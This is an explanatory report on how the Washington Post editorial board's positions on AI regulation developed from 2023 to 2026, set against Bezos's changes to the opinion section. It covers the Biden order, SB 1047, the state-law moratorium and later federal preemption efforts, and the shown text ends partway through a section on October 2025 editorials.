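# The Washington Post editorial board on AI regulation, 2023–2025

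## The editorial board and the changes in the opinion section

The Washington Post is a daily newspaper based in Washington, D.C. Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, has owned it since 2013. Like most large American newspapers, it publishes editorials, which are unsigned articles that state the newspaper's official opinion. The editorial board, a small group of opinion journalists, decides what positions to take and writes the editorials.

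Between 2023 and 2025, American politicians argued over who should regulate artificial intelligence and how strictly. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (the Biden order), on the safe development and use of AI. California's legislature then passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In 2025, some members of Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years. This proposal (the moratorium) was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

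Between 2023 and 2025, the Post's owner overruled the editorial board on a presidential endorsement and later set principles for the whole opinion section, and the section's editor quit. Judging whether the newspaper's position on AI regulation also changed requires knowing which articles state that position and who was deciding it when each was published.

### Editorials and the articles around them

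The October 2020 version of The Washington Post's *The Post's View* defines editorials as the views of the newspaper "as an institution", which board members settle by debate. Members keep earlier editorials in mind when they take a position. They have no part in news coverage, and news reporters and editors never join the board's discussions.

The board meets, reviews a draft, and suggests changes and edits, a Post staff member told the Columbia Journalism Review for *The Washington Post opinion editor approved a Harris endorsement* (2024). An editorial need not reflect every member's view. Jonathan Capehart, a board member since 2007, left in December 2022 after a dispute over an editorial about a Senate runoff in Georgia, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). Ruth Marcus, who sat on the board for two decades, wrote in *For The Post, the wrong choice at the worst possible time* (2024) that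 perhaps not even the editor of the page agrees with every position. She also granted that the owner is entitled to a page that reflects the owner's point of view. The media blogger Kennedy, in *‘Things happen’*, likewise treats an unsigned editorial as the voice of the newspaper, including Bezos.

A news story comes from the newsroom and doesn't state the board's position. If a Post reporter quotes six critics of a California bill, the board may still favor the bill. A signed column gives the view of the staff columnist who wrote it, and a guest op-ed gives the view of its outside author. "Op-ed" is short for "opposite the editorial page". Michigan Public's *Jeff Bezos' revamp of 'Washington Post' opinions leads editor to quit* (2025) notes that pieces there often contradicted the publisher's editorial line.

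The Post does not necessarily support the people whose guest op-eds it publishes. In May 2025 it published an editorial against the appointment of Jeanine Pirro, a former Fox News host, as the top federal prosecutor in Washington. In August it ran a guest op-ed by Pirro calling for harsher treatment of young offenders. Kennedy thought the editors were right to print it, since Pirro was a senior official writing about a matter in the news.

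Washington City Paper reported that the Post went from three printed editorials a day to one under David Shipley, who became opinion editor in 2022. Because the Post printed so few editorials, the lack of one on a particular AI bill is weak evidence that the board had no view of the bill.

### From the blocked endorsement to a new editor

In the autumn of 2024 two board members, Charles Lane and Stephen Stromberg, spent several weeks drafting an endorsement of Kamala Harris for president. About a week before the decision became public, Shipley told the board that the endorsement was on track, according to CJR's source. On October 25 the publisher, Will Lewis, announced that the Post would no longer endorse presidential candidates, a decision Bezos had made. *Post Editorial Board Members Step Down in Wake of Endorsement Decision* (Roig-Franzia, 2024), the newspaper's own report, cites two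 board members who said Shipley had not shared the draft with the full board before the announcement.

That episode showed that Bezos would overrule the board on a matter he cared about. But the announcement gave the remaining editorial writers no direction on policy questions such as taxes or technology.

Four months later, on February 26, 2025, Bezos wrote to staff that the opinion section would publish every day "in support and defense of two pillars: personal liberties and free markets". It would also cover other topics but leave opposing viewpoints to other publishers. He argued that a newspaper no longer needed to offer readers the full range of opinion because the internet did so. Nieman Lab's *Jeff Bezos declares opinions questioning “free markets” no longer welcome* (2025) set this passage beside his pre-election praise for an independent press.

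Bezos had offered Shipley the job of running the new section if his answer was "hell yes", but Shipley resigned. He told his writers that he had wanted a "broader, pluralistic place", Michigan Public reported, and he had pointed out to Bezos that the Wall Street Journal's opinion pages had followed a similar pro-market policy for decades. The memo did not apply to the newsroom, and Matt Murray, the executive editor, told reporters that their work remained independent.

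The two pillars leave much about AI regulation open. A writer committed to free markets will probably be wary of heavy duties on developers, but that commitment does not settle whether Congress or the states should write any duties that are imposed.

Marcus resigned on March 10, 2025, after Lewis declined to run a column in which she disagreed with the memo. In her resignation letter, which Folkenflik obtained, she warned that readers would stop trusting columnists to write what they believed (*Top Washington Post columnist resigns, accusing publisher of killing piece*, 2025). The section lost a signed columnist, but the editorial board's membership didn't change because she had left the board in 2023.

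Shipley's deputy Mary Duenwald ran the section in the interim, according to KRDO. On June 11 the Post named a permanent successor, Adam O'Neal, then a Washington correspondent for The Economist. O'Neal had earlier written editorials for the Wall Street Journal (Roush, 2025, *The Economist’s O’Neal to become Washington Post opinion editor*). When he started in July, he emailed staff to promise changes that would be "ambitious and thorough", deny that the project was partisan, and welcome debate "within the twin pillars" (quoted in Fox News, *Washington Post's new opinion editor promises ambitious changes*).

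Marcus is the best-placed witness to how far O'Neal changed the editorials, but she had quit over the policy he was carrying out. In *How Jeff Bezos Brought Down the Washington Post*, Marcus (2026) wrote that he moved both unsigned editorials and signed columns "dramatically to the right". She supported this by quoting editorials that praised President Trump's White House ballroom and his renaming of the Defense Department, and she acknowledged that some others criticized him. One of those, in November 2025, attacked Trump's warm reception of the Saudi crown prince, and was praised by Kennedy, a critic of the section's new leadership. None of this bears directly on AI. A general move to the right would not show where the board stood on preemption, because conservatives have their own reasons to dislike a policy that takes power away from the states.

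O'Neal stayed for about a year. *Washington Post Opinion Editor Adam O'Neal to Step Down After One Year* (Katz, 2026) reported that he announced on July 31, 2026, that he would leave at the end of August. Every editorial from August to December 2025 was therefore published during his tenure.

### Who sat on the board

The board's membership was changing well before the endorsement dispute. At the end of 2022, deputy opinion editor Karen Tumulty led the board, with Stromberg as her deputy, according to *WaPo Opinion names six to leadership team* (Ahmed, 2022). Marcus stepped away in 2023. Shadi Hamid, a scholar of religion and foreign policy, joined on October 1 of that year, according to Talking Biz News. Biden signed his AI order a few weeks later.

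Washington City Paper later counted twelve members: Shipley, Lane, Stromberg, Duenwald, Hamid, David Hoffman, James Hohmann, Heather Long, Mili Mitra, Eduardo Porter, Keith Richburg and Molly Roberts. By late October 2024 Hamid and Long were no longer on the list, which left ten. Hoffman, Mitra and Roberts stepped down on October 28 in response to the endorsement decision. The seven who remained were Shipley, Lane, Stromberg, Duenwald, Hohmann, Porter and Richburg.

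Roberts is the most important board member for AI. The Washington Post's roster of October 2020 already listed her as the board's specialist on "technology and society", and her biography at the legal publication Lawfare, *Molly Roberts*, gives technology and legal affairs as her subjects on the board. The Post's own story, Semafor's *More editorial board members resign at Washington Post* and Axios' *Nearly a third of Washington Post's editorial board stepping down* (2024) all date her departure to October 28, 2024. She was therefore a member when Biden signed his order and when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but not at any point in 2025.

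Editorials carry no byline. Given her subject, she probably drafted many of the ones on technology, but that does not prove she wrote any particular one, and the whole board was responsible for them. She left the board over the Harris endorsement, not AI. CJR reported that she stayed at the newspaper as a columnist until the buyouts of summer 2025. Her columns from that period express her own opinions and are no guide to the board's.

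Hohmann, who later became deputy opinion editor, came from the newsroom. He had been a national political correspondent and had written The Daily 202, the Post's main political newsletter, according to WPR's *James Hohmann*. He was not yet on the board in October 2020 but had joined by the time of the twelve-member roster. People who had spoken to him told Washington City Paper that he took the lead on the board's few editorials about the District of Columbia. He stayed when the three others left, so the later leadership included at least one person who had helped decide editorials under Shipley.

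The rest of the board under O'Neal is harder to reconstruct. Stromberg went to the New York Times after almost two decades at the Post, according to Talking Biz News' *NYT Opinion hires Stromberg as editor for politics, economics*. The Post also advertised for an op-ed editor whose duties would include unsigned editorials, so people outside the board's formal membership could write for it.

### Three dates to check

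The Post's editorials from 2023 to 2025 fall into four periods, separated by Bezos's two interventions and the arrival of the editor who carried out his plan. The editor arrived more than four months after the second intervention.

| Period | Opinion editor | Conditions on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Until October 25, 2024 | David Shipley | Roberts covers technology; no declared creed |
| October 25, 2024, to February 26, 2025 | David Shipley | No presidential endorsements; Roberts leaves on October 28; still no creed |
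| February 26 to July 2025 | Mary Duenwald, as interim editor | Bezos's two pillars apply |
| From July 2025 | Adam O'Neal | The two pillars apply; O'Neal is remaking the section |

The dates rule out some explanations for a change in the board's position on AI. If the position changed in January 2025, neither the memo nor O'Neal can be the cause, though the loss of the board's technology specialist might be. If it changed in June 2025, the memo could be the cause, but O'Neal's editorship could not, because he had been appointed but had not started. In that third period, ten weeks or more after the memo, the board still opposed one of Trump's appointments in its editorial against Pirro, which counts against treating February 26 as the day the opinion page changed sides.

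In his first interview as opinion editor, O'Neal called the editorial pages a "work in progress" and said the board's voice was still developing, Fox News reported. So an editorial from his first weeks may owe more to the people already there than to him.

### Three questions for comparing editorials

Labels such as "for regulation" and "against regulation" are too broad for editorials on measures as different as a presidential order, a state bill and a limit on state power. Three questions distinguish the positions that these labels group together.

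1. Should the federal government bind developers of advanced models?
2. Should states bind them?
3. Should federal law override state law, and if so, only once a federal standard exists?

The board may answer only one of these questions in an editorial. Its praise for the Biden order is some evidence of its view on federal duties, but a board could welcome an executive order and still think a statute premature. Its opposition to SB 1047 might come from a belief that no state should regulate AI developers, or from a dislike of that bill's terms. Only the first reason would answer the question about states in general.

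Suppose a newspaper argues in 2024 that Congress should require safety tests for the largest AI models and that California should leave the matter to Congress, because a company that sells one model in fifty states cannot sensibly meet fifty definitions of a safe one. In 2025 it supports a federal law that requires testing nationwide and cancels the state rules. Both editorials favor federal requirements and oppose state ones, and the newspaper's support for preemption follows from the reason it gave in 2024. The second editorial sounds more hostile to regulation because the law it supports would strike down existing state laws.

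Suppose that in 2025 the newspaper backs a ban on state AI laws while Congress has passed no testing requirement. Developers would then face no such requirement from either level of government. If the newspaper still calls for federal tests, it has kept its aim and is accepting a gap for now, perhaps hoping Congress will fill it. If it has dropped the call for tests, its answer to the first question has changed, even though it can still truthfully say that it always preferred federal rules to state ones.

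## Editorials on the Biden order and SB 1047, 2023 to early 2025

The Post's editorial board wanted AI companies to pay for the creative work they used, on terms that still let the industry grow. It took that position in a December 17, 2023 editorial, about seven weeks after Biden signed his order and before Bezos announced his two pillars. No Post editorial on the order or on SB 1047 has been found, though one may exist.

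### The copyright editorial of December 2023

Developers trained generative AI programs on text, pictures and music made by people, much of it gathered without permission or payment. In late 2023, American courts had not settled whether this broke copyright law. The board addressed this in "AI could threaten creators — but only if humans let it". Currier (2023), in *Intellectual Property (IP), Artificial Intelligence (AI), Open Movements (OM)*, a University of Pittsburgh professor's blog, lists the editorial board as the author. The source list in Ethics Unwrapped's *Artificial Intelligence, Democracy, and Danger* gives the same author, title and date, so this is an editorial, not a column.

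In the passage that Currier reproduced, the board suggested "a broader rethinking of copyright" that would give creators "some recompense" when an AI program takes in their work and makes something new from it. The board thought existing law did not contemplate that use. It said new rules might borrow from what some AI companies were already doing, but should not be "so punishing that the AI industry has no room to grow".

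Very different laws would fit that description. A compulsory license would let developers use any published work for a set fee, while a consent rule would let each author refuse, and a developer might lose access to whole archives. The board's concern for the industry's growth is more consistent with the license, but the board doesn't choose between them in this passage.

The Post could have made money from a payment rule, because it owns a large archive of copyrighted articles. (The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the same issue ten days later.) The board's support for payment is therefore only modest evidence that it was willing to regulate AI companies in general. The limit it put on payment is slightly better evidence of its views, because that limit went against the newspaper's own interest.

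The board's position on copyright also doesn't show whether it trusted Congress or the states to regulate AI, because copyright is already mainly a federal matter. The Constitution gives Congress the power to grant copyrights, in a clause about "the progress of science and useful arts" that the board echoed in its closing line, and federal copyright law overrides equivalent state laws.

### What the Biden order required

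The order's main requirement for private companies was that they tell the government about the largest AI systems they were developing and share the results of safety tests. Biden (2023), in *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over private industry for national defense. He said the requirement would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them. But the order created no license and gave no official the power to block a release because of worrying test results.

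The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An administration official quoted in IBJ's *Biden signs AI executive order, the most expansive regulatory attempt yet* said the testing rules probably would "not catch any system currently on the market" and were meant for the next generation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* (2024) warned against too much regulation, but it described the reporting duty as modest and found almost no other regulation in the order.

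Most of the order told federal agencies what to do. The Energy Department was to ensure that AI systems did not add to chemical, biological or nuclear dangers, and the Commerce Department was to help develop standards for labeling AI-generated content. Landlords and federal contractors would get guidance on avoiding bias in AI tools. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who favors AI regulation, told Scientific American that the order was "really, really big", partly because it set up bodies whose primary task would be AI.

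A president can direct agencies by executive order but needs Congress to impose broad new duties on private firms. The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023) identified the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law as the order's main limit, and Biden said at the signing that "we still need Congress to act".

Praising the order would therefore have committed the board to very little. The Dominion Post (2023), a West Virginia newspaper, came close to complaining that the order was too weak. Its editorial called the order the most sweeping attempt at AI regulation so far but said it could impose "few requirements". That editorial is easy to mistake for one by the Washington Post because the newspapers have similar names and it cites the Washington Post's finding that an image generator, asked for a person cleaning, produced only images of women.

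A week before Biden signed the order, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and White House science adviser Arati Prabhakar both said at a Washington Post Live event that Congress had a role to play in regulating AI, IBJ reported. Guests of Washington Post Live, the newspaper's events business, speak for themselves, not for the editorial board.

The order lasted less than fifteen months. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, as The New York Review of Books noted during the campaign, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. By then Roberts, the board's technology specialist, had left, but Bezos had not yet written his memo telling the board to defend free markets. An editorial from that week would be unusually useful because it would show whether the board still cared about federal reporting duties before it received the memo.

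### What SB 1047 would have done

SB 1047 was a bill with penalties, so supporting it would have meant much more than supporting the Biden order. California's legislature passed it in late August 2024 with votes from both parties. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) contrasted this with Congress's failure to pass any comparable law.

The bill used the same computing threshold as the Biden order and added a cost threshold. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions of them. *Innovation Can't Win*, a critical summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, presents the two thresholds as alternatives, but a new model had to exceed both to be covered. A start-up training a small model would have had no obligations under the bill.

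SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to write a safety plan before training began and to be able to shut the model down promptly. The blogger Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that most of the required safeguards amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that supply the computing power for training and created a state Board of Frontier Models. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as the use of AI to make a biological weapon that kills large numbers of people. The state attorney general would have enforced it in court, with civil penalties for violations that caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

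*Innovation Can't Win* objected that a "kill switch" makes little sense for open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run elsewhere. The bill's final text partly met this objection, because its shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer still controlled. Developers who released their weights had more reason to worry about another clause, which required them to take reasonable care that modified versions would not enable critical harm. They could not supervise everyone who might modify a model.

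Lobbying was so heavy that Governor Newsom said the bill "had created its own weather system", according to Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed*. When he vetoed it on September 29, his main complaint was that it sorted models by size and cost. In his veto message, quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. He also argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give people a "false sense of security" (GZERO Media, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*). Newsom asked for a later bill aimed at high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data, and pointed to 17 other AI bills he had signed in recent weeks. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive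 corporations".

Newsom's point about small models is weaker than it looks. If they can be as dangerous as large ones, that is a reason to cover both, not to exempt the largest. He could answer that a law that seemed complete would have made a better one harder to pass. He also endorsed the bill's safety goals and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted while Congress had not acted, so he was not arguing that states should stay out.

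Some opponents did object to California acting. In *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*, in the conservative American Spectator, Greenhut warned that SB 1047 would have become the "de facto national standard", set by the country's most progressive legislature. He also quoted his colleague Adam Thierer, who argued that regulation should deal with what AI systems do in the world and not restrict their underlying capabilities.

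Greenhut's worry about a national standard counts against almost any strict California law for AI developers, however well drafted, and anyone who shares it will probably welcome preemption. Thierer's objection applies equally to a federal law with the same design.

### Articles that can pass for editorials

Greenhut also quoted the Washington Post's description of the veto as "a major win for tech companies" and for the investors who joined them in fighting the bill. The phrase almost certainly comes from a news story, so it does not show that the editorial board regretted the veto. Greenhut opens by complaining about "the news" of the veto, puts the Post's phrase beside a Politico story, and uses the word "editorial" only for an article from the Southern California News Group.

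The quoted words are neutral on the bill. They report who had lobbied and who got what they wanted. Greenhut, who was delighted by the veto, agreed that it was a win for those companies, but he complained that the press had covered it as a story about lobbying instead of one about how a free society treats new inventions. His complaint was about the Post's reporters and is not evidence of the editorial board's view.

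The other case could distort a comparison over time more. *Regulators reflexively try to strangle disruptive tech. Now it's AI's turn*, an opinion article the Post published on October 25, 2024, ridiculed the Biden order and a speech on AI risk that Vice President Harris had given in London. It relied on the economist John Cochrane, who doubts that officials can foresee a new technology's dangers. On this argument, airplane safety regulators in 1910 could not have imagined modern airliners and might have stifled air travel. The article added that a government as cautious as today's would have regulated tractors in 1900 to calm farm workers, who were then more than a third of working Americans.

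A music forum reposted the whole text without a byline, under a heading that named the newspaper, so a reader there could take it for the Post's own position on the Biden order. The prose reads very much like that of George F. Will, who has written a signed conservative column for the Post since the 1970s, and he is probably the author.

The editorial board is unlikely to have written the article, given its date. The board had been preparing to endorse Harris until the publisher ruled out an endorsement that same day, so it probably would not have mocked her in an editorial then. The article also opposes regulating a young technology at all, whereas ten months earlier the board had asked for a new legal rule on AI and worried only about how strict it would be.

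This article is one columnist's opinion. If a researcher counted it as an editorial, the Post would seem to have turned against federal AI rules four months before Bezos sent his memo, and the memo would seem irrelevant to the newspaper's position on AI.

Articles sometimes attribute a columnist's view to the Post even though their own text shows whose view it is. The National Pulse's *WaPo* said that the Washington Post "wants" the government to adopt AI very quickly across whole agencies, but its next paragraph attributes the idea to Josh Tyrangiel, who wrote a column on AI for the Post.

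### The board's answers before February 26, 2025

| Question | The board's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Should the federal government bind developers of advanced models? | Yes, to compensate creators, within limits | Implied |
| | On safety tests and reporting | Not found |
| Should states bind them? | None | Not found |
| Should federal law override state law, and only once a federal standard exists? | None | Not found |

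The first answer is only implied, because the board asked for a change in copyright without saying who should make it. Congress could amend the statute, or courts could interpret the existing one more strictly. Either would be a federal action that imposes costs on AI developers. A duty to pay novelists has little to do with a duty to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, so the board could have opposed every safety rule proposed in 2025 without contradicting what it wrote about copyright in 2023.

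## Editorials on federal preemption and state laws since February 2025

In May 2025, less than three months after Bezos's memo, the Post's opinion section published a piece by two outside researchers arguing against the moratorium. No Post editorial on the moratorium, California's new safety law, Trump's AI plans or the federal proposals of 2026 has been found, though one may exist. OPB's *‘Washington Post’ editorials omit a key disclosure* (2025) describes the closest one from 2025, an October 18 editorial urging local authorities in Washington to approve self-driving cars faster.

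The federal proposals of 2025 differed on whether a federal standard would replace state AI laws, and they came under two different opinion editors.

| Date in 2025 | Measure | Federal standard to replace state laws | Opinion editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Ten-year moratorium in the House budget bill | None | Mary Duenwald (interim) |
| End of June | Five-year version in the Senate | None | Mary Duenwald (interim) |
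| July 23 | Trump's AI Action Plan | None | Adam O'Neal |
| September 29 | SB 53, a California law | Not applicable | Adam O'Neal |
| November | Attempt to add preemption to the defense bill | Unclear | Adam O'Neal |
| December 11 | Trump's executive order | Promised for later | Adam O'Neal |

### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium into H.R. 1, the tax and spending bill that Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill". The moratorium would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing laws that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years after enactment, according to R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Automated decision systems include software that ranks job applicants or prospective tenants. General fraud laws would still have applied to companies that used AI to commit fraud.

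Supporters argued that a pause would keep rules consistent nationwide and give Congress time to write a national framework, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). But the bill contained no framework and set no deadline for one. The moratorium was therefore not preemption under the Carnegie Endowment's narrower definition, in which Congress overrides state laws "with national-level standards".

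The two sides disagreed partly about how a pause would affect Congress. Each new state law gains defenders who will resist a national replacement, which is a reason to stop states early. But a company facing fifty sets of rules has a strong reason to ask Congress for a single set, and the moratorium would have removed that reason for a decade. A newspaper that wanted federal safety tests could have supported or opposed the moratorium, depending on which effect it thought was stronger.

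The Washington Post published a guest op-ed against the moratorium, *A dangerous plan to ‘win’ the AI race is circulating* (Brennen and Sanderson, 2025), while the bill was before Congress. Scott Brennen and Zeve Sanderson, who both ran research centers at New York University, asked why Congress would put Americans at risk by releasing AI from state laws. They called the moratorium "extraordinarily broad" because it covered existing laws as well as new ones, and argued that states had protected consumers while the federal government failed to act.

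Under Bezos's memo, the editors could easily have rejected the op-ed's defense of state regulation as contrary to free markets, but the section under Duenwald published it. Perhaps the editors saw the moratorium as a dispute about which government should act, which the memo did not address. Whatever their reason, the op-ed does not show the board's own view.

The section remained open to part of this argument after O'Neal took over. On May 22, 2026, it published *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, a guest op-ed by Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley. Liccardo (2026) complained that the Trump administration had proposed penalizing states with AI safety rules "without any federal substitute". His headline suited a free-market page better than Brennen and Sanderson's did, but he objected, much as they had, to banning state rules without replacing them.

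### The Senate's five-year version

The House passed the bill on May 22, 2025, by a single vote. In the Senate, a budget bill needs only a simple majority, but its provisions must have a real effect on federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore rewrote the ban as a funding condition. A state that accepted certain federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

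At the end of June, Cruz agreed on a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The compromise cut the pause to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness, provided the laws did not unduly burden AI systems. Critics feared that companies would use this condition to challenge the laws the compromise was meant to protect.

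Blackburn abandoned the moratorium deal on June 30. She said that Congress could not block states from protecting their citizens until it had passed federal protections for children and for online privacy.

Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The margin exaggerates the provision's unpopularity, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. Trump signed the budget bill on July 4 without a moratorium. Lima-Strong (2025) observed in *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate* that this left states free to keep legislating.

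The whole dispute took place between Bezos's memo and O'Neal's first day, so an editorial about it would be the best available test of whether the memo alone changed the board's position on AI. An editorial opposing the moratorium would show that the memo had not made the board hostile to state rules.

### The Action Plan and SB 53

The White House returned to the subject on July 23 in its AI Action Plan, which listed policies for keeping the United States ahead in AI. The plan told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and to give less where those rules might make the spending ineffective. It also told them not to interfere with "prudent" state laws that did not unduly restrict innovation. The plan left agencies to decide which laws were prudent, so the board could have praised it in an editorial without taking a position on any particular state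 law.

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed California's SB 53. Scott Wiener sponsored both bills. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office promised that the law would "both boost innovation and protect public safety".

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Each large developer must write, follow and publish a company-wide safety framework, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, which estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so start-ups are exempt from the heaviest duties. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and large developers can face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require a shutdown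 capability. It uses existing state agencies rather than creating a new regulator, as the Carnegie Endowment noted in 2026.

Because SB 53 requires so little of developers, the board's position on it would be better evidence of its view of state regulation than its position on SB 1047. If the board opposed both bills, it would probably object to any state rule on developers' safety practices, while opposition to SB 1047 alone would show that it cared more about that bill's terms than about which government wrote them.

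### The defense bill and the December order

On November 17, 2025, reports emerged that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, described the plan as a second try at the failed moratorium. Trump backed the idea the next day. He declared that month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as quoted by WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation.

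Trump seemed to be calling for preemption with a national standard, but nobody outside the negotiations could check whether the provision contained one. Bullock (2025) wrote in *AI Federalism* on November 24 that its sponsors had still not published the text. He suspected that it would resemble the budget-bill provision, because they were rushing it into a must-pass bill. An editorial that month calling for a single national standard would have endorsed Trump's stated goal, but not necessarily the provision.

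Congressional negotiators left the provision out of their compromise text of the defense bill, and Trump turned to an executive order, which he signed on December 11. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to publish an evaluation of state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy, as EPI's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws* explains. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money, a method Cruz had tried in June.

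According to the order's text in the Federal Register (2025), the administration also wanted Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would forbid conflicting state laws, protect children and respect copyrights. Trump ordered his advisers to draft that legislation, but not to propose overriding state laws on child safety or on states' own purchases of AI. If the board still held its 2023 view on paying creators, it would have had some reason to welcome the mention of copyright, although the order did not require anyone to pay creators.

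The order singled out Colorado for its main criticism of a particular state, objecting to its ban on "algorithmic discrimination". According to the order, the ban might force AI models to produce false results to avoid treating groups of people differently, and some state laws unlawfully regulated conduct outside the state. These claims are for a judge to decide. Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, described preemption as the order's aim, but the order could not achieve it alone. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025), the Constitution gives the president no power to override state AI laws by decree, and Congress had not delegated any.

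The order therefore put pressure on states first and promised a federal standard later. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* criticized the administration for acting against state laws well before any durable federal framework existed. Supporters could reply that states would keep adding laws while Congress deliberated. An editorial might agree with Trump that the country needs one standard and with CSIS that he should not have started with state laws, so readers could not infer its view of preemption from its overall view of the order.

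### Editorials from 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that did contain a federal standard, the Great American AI Act. WLF described it as a nationwide regulatory framework that would preempt state laws. Someone concerned mainly about the cost of fifty different rulebooks should have liked this draft better than the moratorium, though someone who mainly wanted fewer rules might have preferred the moratorium.

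The Post's known editorials on AI from 2026 mostly defend data centers, but one from April 30 comes closer to discussing regulation. It attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for inviting two Chinese academics to the Capitol to urge Americans, in the board's words, "to slow-roll our pursuit of artificial intelligence". The board added, "Of course that's what Beijing wants Washington to do." *What's Happened to the WaPo Opinion Page Since Bezos Took the Wheel?*, a hostile review of the opinion page in Common Dreams, quotes both passages.

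A board that thinks a slower pace helps Beijing will probably dislike rules that delay the release of new models, but it would not necessarily dislike SB 53, since publishing a safety framework takes little time. The editorial also does not show that the board kept a position from 2025, because no 2025 position on these measures is available for comparison.

Common Dreams and Robinson (2026) both searched the page for articles that served Bezos's interests. Robinson reviewed a year of editorials up to April in *The Bezos Post Editorial Page Has Become a Mouthpiece for Pro-Billionaire Propaganda*. Both critics wrote at length about data centers, but neither mentioned preemption. This is some indirect evidence that the board did not campaign loudly against state AI laws, because the critics would have had good reason to quote such a campaign. They could still have missed a single editorial,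 and one favoring federal safety rules would have been of little use to their argument.

Their lists also need checking before anyone counts the articles. Common Dreams called a group of headlines "editorials", but two of them match articles that Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Loves Data Centers* (2026) identified as guest columns.

### The three questions after the memo

All three comparison questions remain unanswered for the months between Bezos's memo and O'Neal's arrival. After that, there are only hints, most from editorials on other industries.

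Robinson reported that the board opposed the Railway Safety Act, a federal bill introduced after a freight train carrying chemicals derailed in Ohio in 2023. This suggests that the board was reluctant to support new federal safety requirements, though it could still have wanted some for AI developers. Railroads already had a federal safety regulator, whereas AI developers had very few rules to follow.

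The board attacked many state policies, including Washington State's income tax on millionaires, but those attacks do not show that it wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI developers. In its editorial on self-driving cars, the board asked local officials to move faster, which is a complaint about how they used their authority.

The closest hint on preemption is Robinson's report that the board wanted the makers of the weedkiller Roundup shielded from lawsuits over its health effects. Monsanto, the manufacturer, was then asking the Supreme Court to rule that federal pesticide law overrides state-law claims that the label should have warned of cancer. Robinson didn't say whether the board endorsed that argument or preferred another form of protection. If it did endorse the argument, it was supporting preemption where a federal agency already reviews the product and approves its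 label, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have overridden state AI laws with no such agency in place.

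## What could explain a change: the owner, the editors or events

Four weeks before Bezos announced his two pillars, the Post's editorial board was already urging Americans to welcome self-driving cars. Critics later cited another editorial supporting such cars as a possible sign of his influence, because Amazon owns Zoox, which makes driverless taxis.

If the board's editorials on AI changed, the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, may have told the editors what to write. New editorial writers with different views may also have replaced the earlier ones, or politicians may have started debating something new. Reporters have examined Bezos's role most closely.

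### Three editorials in October 2025

NPR's David Folkenflik reported on October 28, 2025, that three Post editorials in two weeks had dealt with matters in which Bezos had a financial or corporate interest. Each took the side that suited him, and none disclosed his interest when first published.

On October 15 the board praised the military's plan for very small nuclear reactors as "a worthy gamble" with possible civilian benefits. A year earlier, Amazon had bought a stake in X-energy, which develops small reactors, to help power its data centers.

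The October 25 editorial defended Trump's demolition of the White House's East Wing to make room for a ballroom. The board conceded that he was acting "in the most jarring manner possible", but argued that the usual approvals would have outlasted his term, according to FOX 21's *East Wing ballroom donations by corporate owners create awkward moments*. Amazon had helped pay for the project. The Post added that fact a day later, after Columbia journalism professor Bill Grueskin asked about it, but did not tell readers it had changed the text.

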